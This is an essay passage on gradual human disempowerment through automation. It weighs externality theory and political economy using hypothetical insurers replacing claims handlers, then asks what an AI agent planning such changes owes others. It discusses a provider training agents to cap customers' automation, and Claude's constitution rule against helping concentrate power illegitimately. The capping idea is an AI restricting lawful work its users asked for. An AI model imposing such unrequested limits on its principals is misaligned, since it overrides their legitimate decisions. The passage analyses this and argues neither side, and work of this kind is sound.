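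Externality theory seems to avoid this argument by measuring an effect as the amount people would pay to prevent it. That works fairly well for a polluted river but badly for labour law, because the handlers would pay for one law and the shareholders for the opposite one, and the shareholders have more money. Measuring harm this way comes close to giving each dollar a vote, which is itself a view of good politics, and one few people would defend openly.

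People who disagree about unions, or about how far to trust AI, may still agree that they want to be able to reverse their decisions if they turn out to be wrong. Officials can protect that ability without relying on one party's programme, though this doesn't settle who should have power. People could also deal with problems as they emerge, a possibility raised in the same online response, as long as the institutions they would need were still working by then.

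The hardest objection to answer is that none of the best political studies isolates what happens when one firm replaces its staff. They follow laws, mergers and whole regions. The evidence for externality theory is hardly better. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use illustrative numbers in their model, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* reports that current models differ widely in which occupations and industries they predict AI will affect. An official who doesn't know how many handlers will lose their jobs can't reliably price the lost sales or the lost influence.

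### What one small delegator is responsible for

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. It doesn't address what someone who makes such a decision owes everyone else, and the literatures on externalities and political economy don't seem to either.

Externality theory at least implies an answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 employers, one that cuts its automation from 1 to 0.8 gives up 0.04 in profit. All 1,000 gain about 0.0001 each, which is too little for any of them to notice but adds up to 0.1, more than the sacrifice. A conscientious employer acting alone should go down to 0.75, below the 0.8 that would be best if everyone cut back, because each unit of automation does more damage while the others are still automating fully. A tax is useful because few companies will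 do this voluntarily.

The answer is less clear if power shifts suddenly. Suppose a law that does $100 million of harm will pass once 25 of 40 insurers have replaced their handlers. The 25th insurer to do so causes all the harm. An insurer that doesn't know how many others have replaced theirs has a one in 40 chance of being the 25th, so its expected share of the harm is $2.5 million, much less than the $20 million a year it would save. If it knows that 30 have already done so, its decision doesn't affect the law. Moral philosophers argue about the same puzzle in cases such as voting and eating meat, and they haven't agreed whether someone in the 31st insurer's position has done anything wrong.

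Political economy suggests looking beyond the replacement itself to the insurer's other decisions. Acemoglu and Robinson write for people who advise governments, so applying their work to an insurer is also an inference. In their work, power belongs mostly to groups, and one insurer out of 40 can do little about the balance between employers and unions. It has much more control over whether it joins a campaign against an automation tax, signs a ten-year contract with a single provider, or dismisses the last people who can settle a claim by hand. Avoiding all three would cost far less than keeping all 400 handlers. Someone who accepted both theories might let the insurer replace its handlers and still blame it for fighting the tax it would have paid for doing so.

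We can reasonably ask only so much of the insurer because it has 39 rivals, but the provider doesn't have that excuse. It deals with all 40 insurers, can foresee the combined effect, and gains influence from it.

### An AI agent that carries out the decision

Suppose the insurer asks an AI agent to plan the change, which means choosing the tasks, drafting the dismissal letters and connecting the new software. No author seems to have applied either theory to what the agent should do.

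In externality theory the agent is a tool, and a correct tax on the insurer would be enough. For ordinary harms, *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes making AI agents act through "A-corps", legal entities with human owners and their own assets, so that there is someone to hold liable. But nobody can sue an A-corp for weakening a union. For this kind of disempowerment the article relies on politics, on the grounds that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That would preserve people's de jure power but not their de facto power.

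Giving everyone a loyal agent may not help either. In the LessWrong comment thread *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, someone who co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues writes that even fully aligned personal AI representatives wouldn't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. The insurer's agent, for instance, would recommend replacing the handlers because that is best for the insurer whatever its rivals do. The commenter isn't certain, and thinks the answer depends on whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together.

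A rule that a provider trains into its agents, by contrast, applies to all its customers at once. If one provider served 400 of the 1,000 employers and its agents never planned automation above 0.8, average automation would fall to 0.92. Total welfare would rise from −0.25 to about −0.228, nearly half the gain from a perfect tax, provided none of the 400 switched providers. But a company that could decide how far 400 employers automate would already have a great deal of power over them.

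The nearest existing rule is in what Anthropic calls the constitution of its AI system, Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article published by the California Law Review, quotes a passage instructing Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The passage compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee refusing to break antitrust law.

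The word "illegitimate" keeps the rule from covering too much. Dismissing claims handlers is lawful and ordinary, so the rule presumably wouldn't stop an agent from planning it. But that means the rule covers a few deliberate seizures of power and not a gradual shift made up of thousands of lawful decisions. Widening it to cover those decisions would leave Anthropic, or whoever trained the agent, to decide which lawful businesses are politically acceptable.

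Lawfare objects that the document borrows the authority of public law even though it is still a corporate product and Anthropic keeps the final say. Anthropic has published the full text and lets anyone use it, so outsiders can compare the rule with how Claude behaves. But they can't stop the company from changing the rule or training the next model differently, so the promise that Claude will refuse even Anthropic is subject to the commitment problem.
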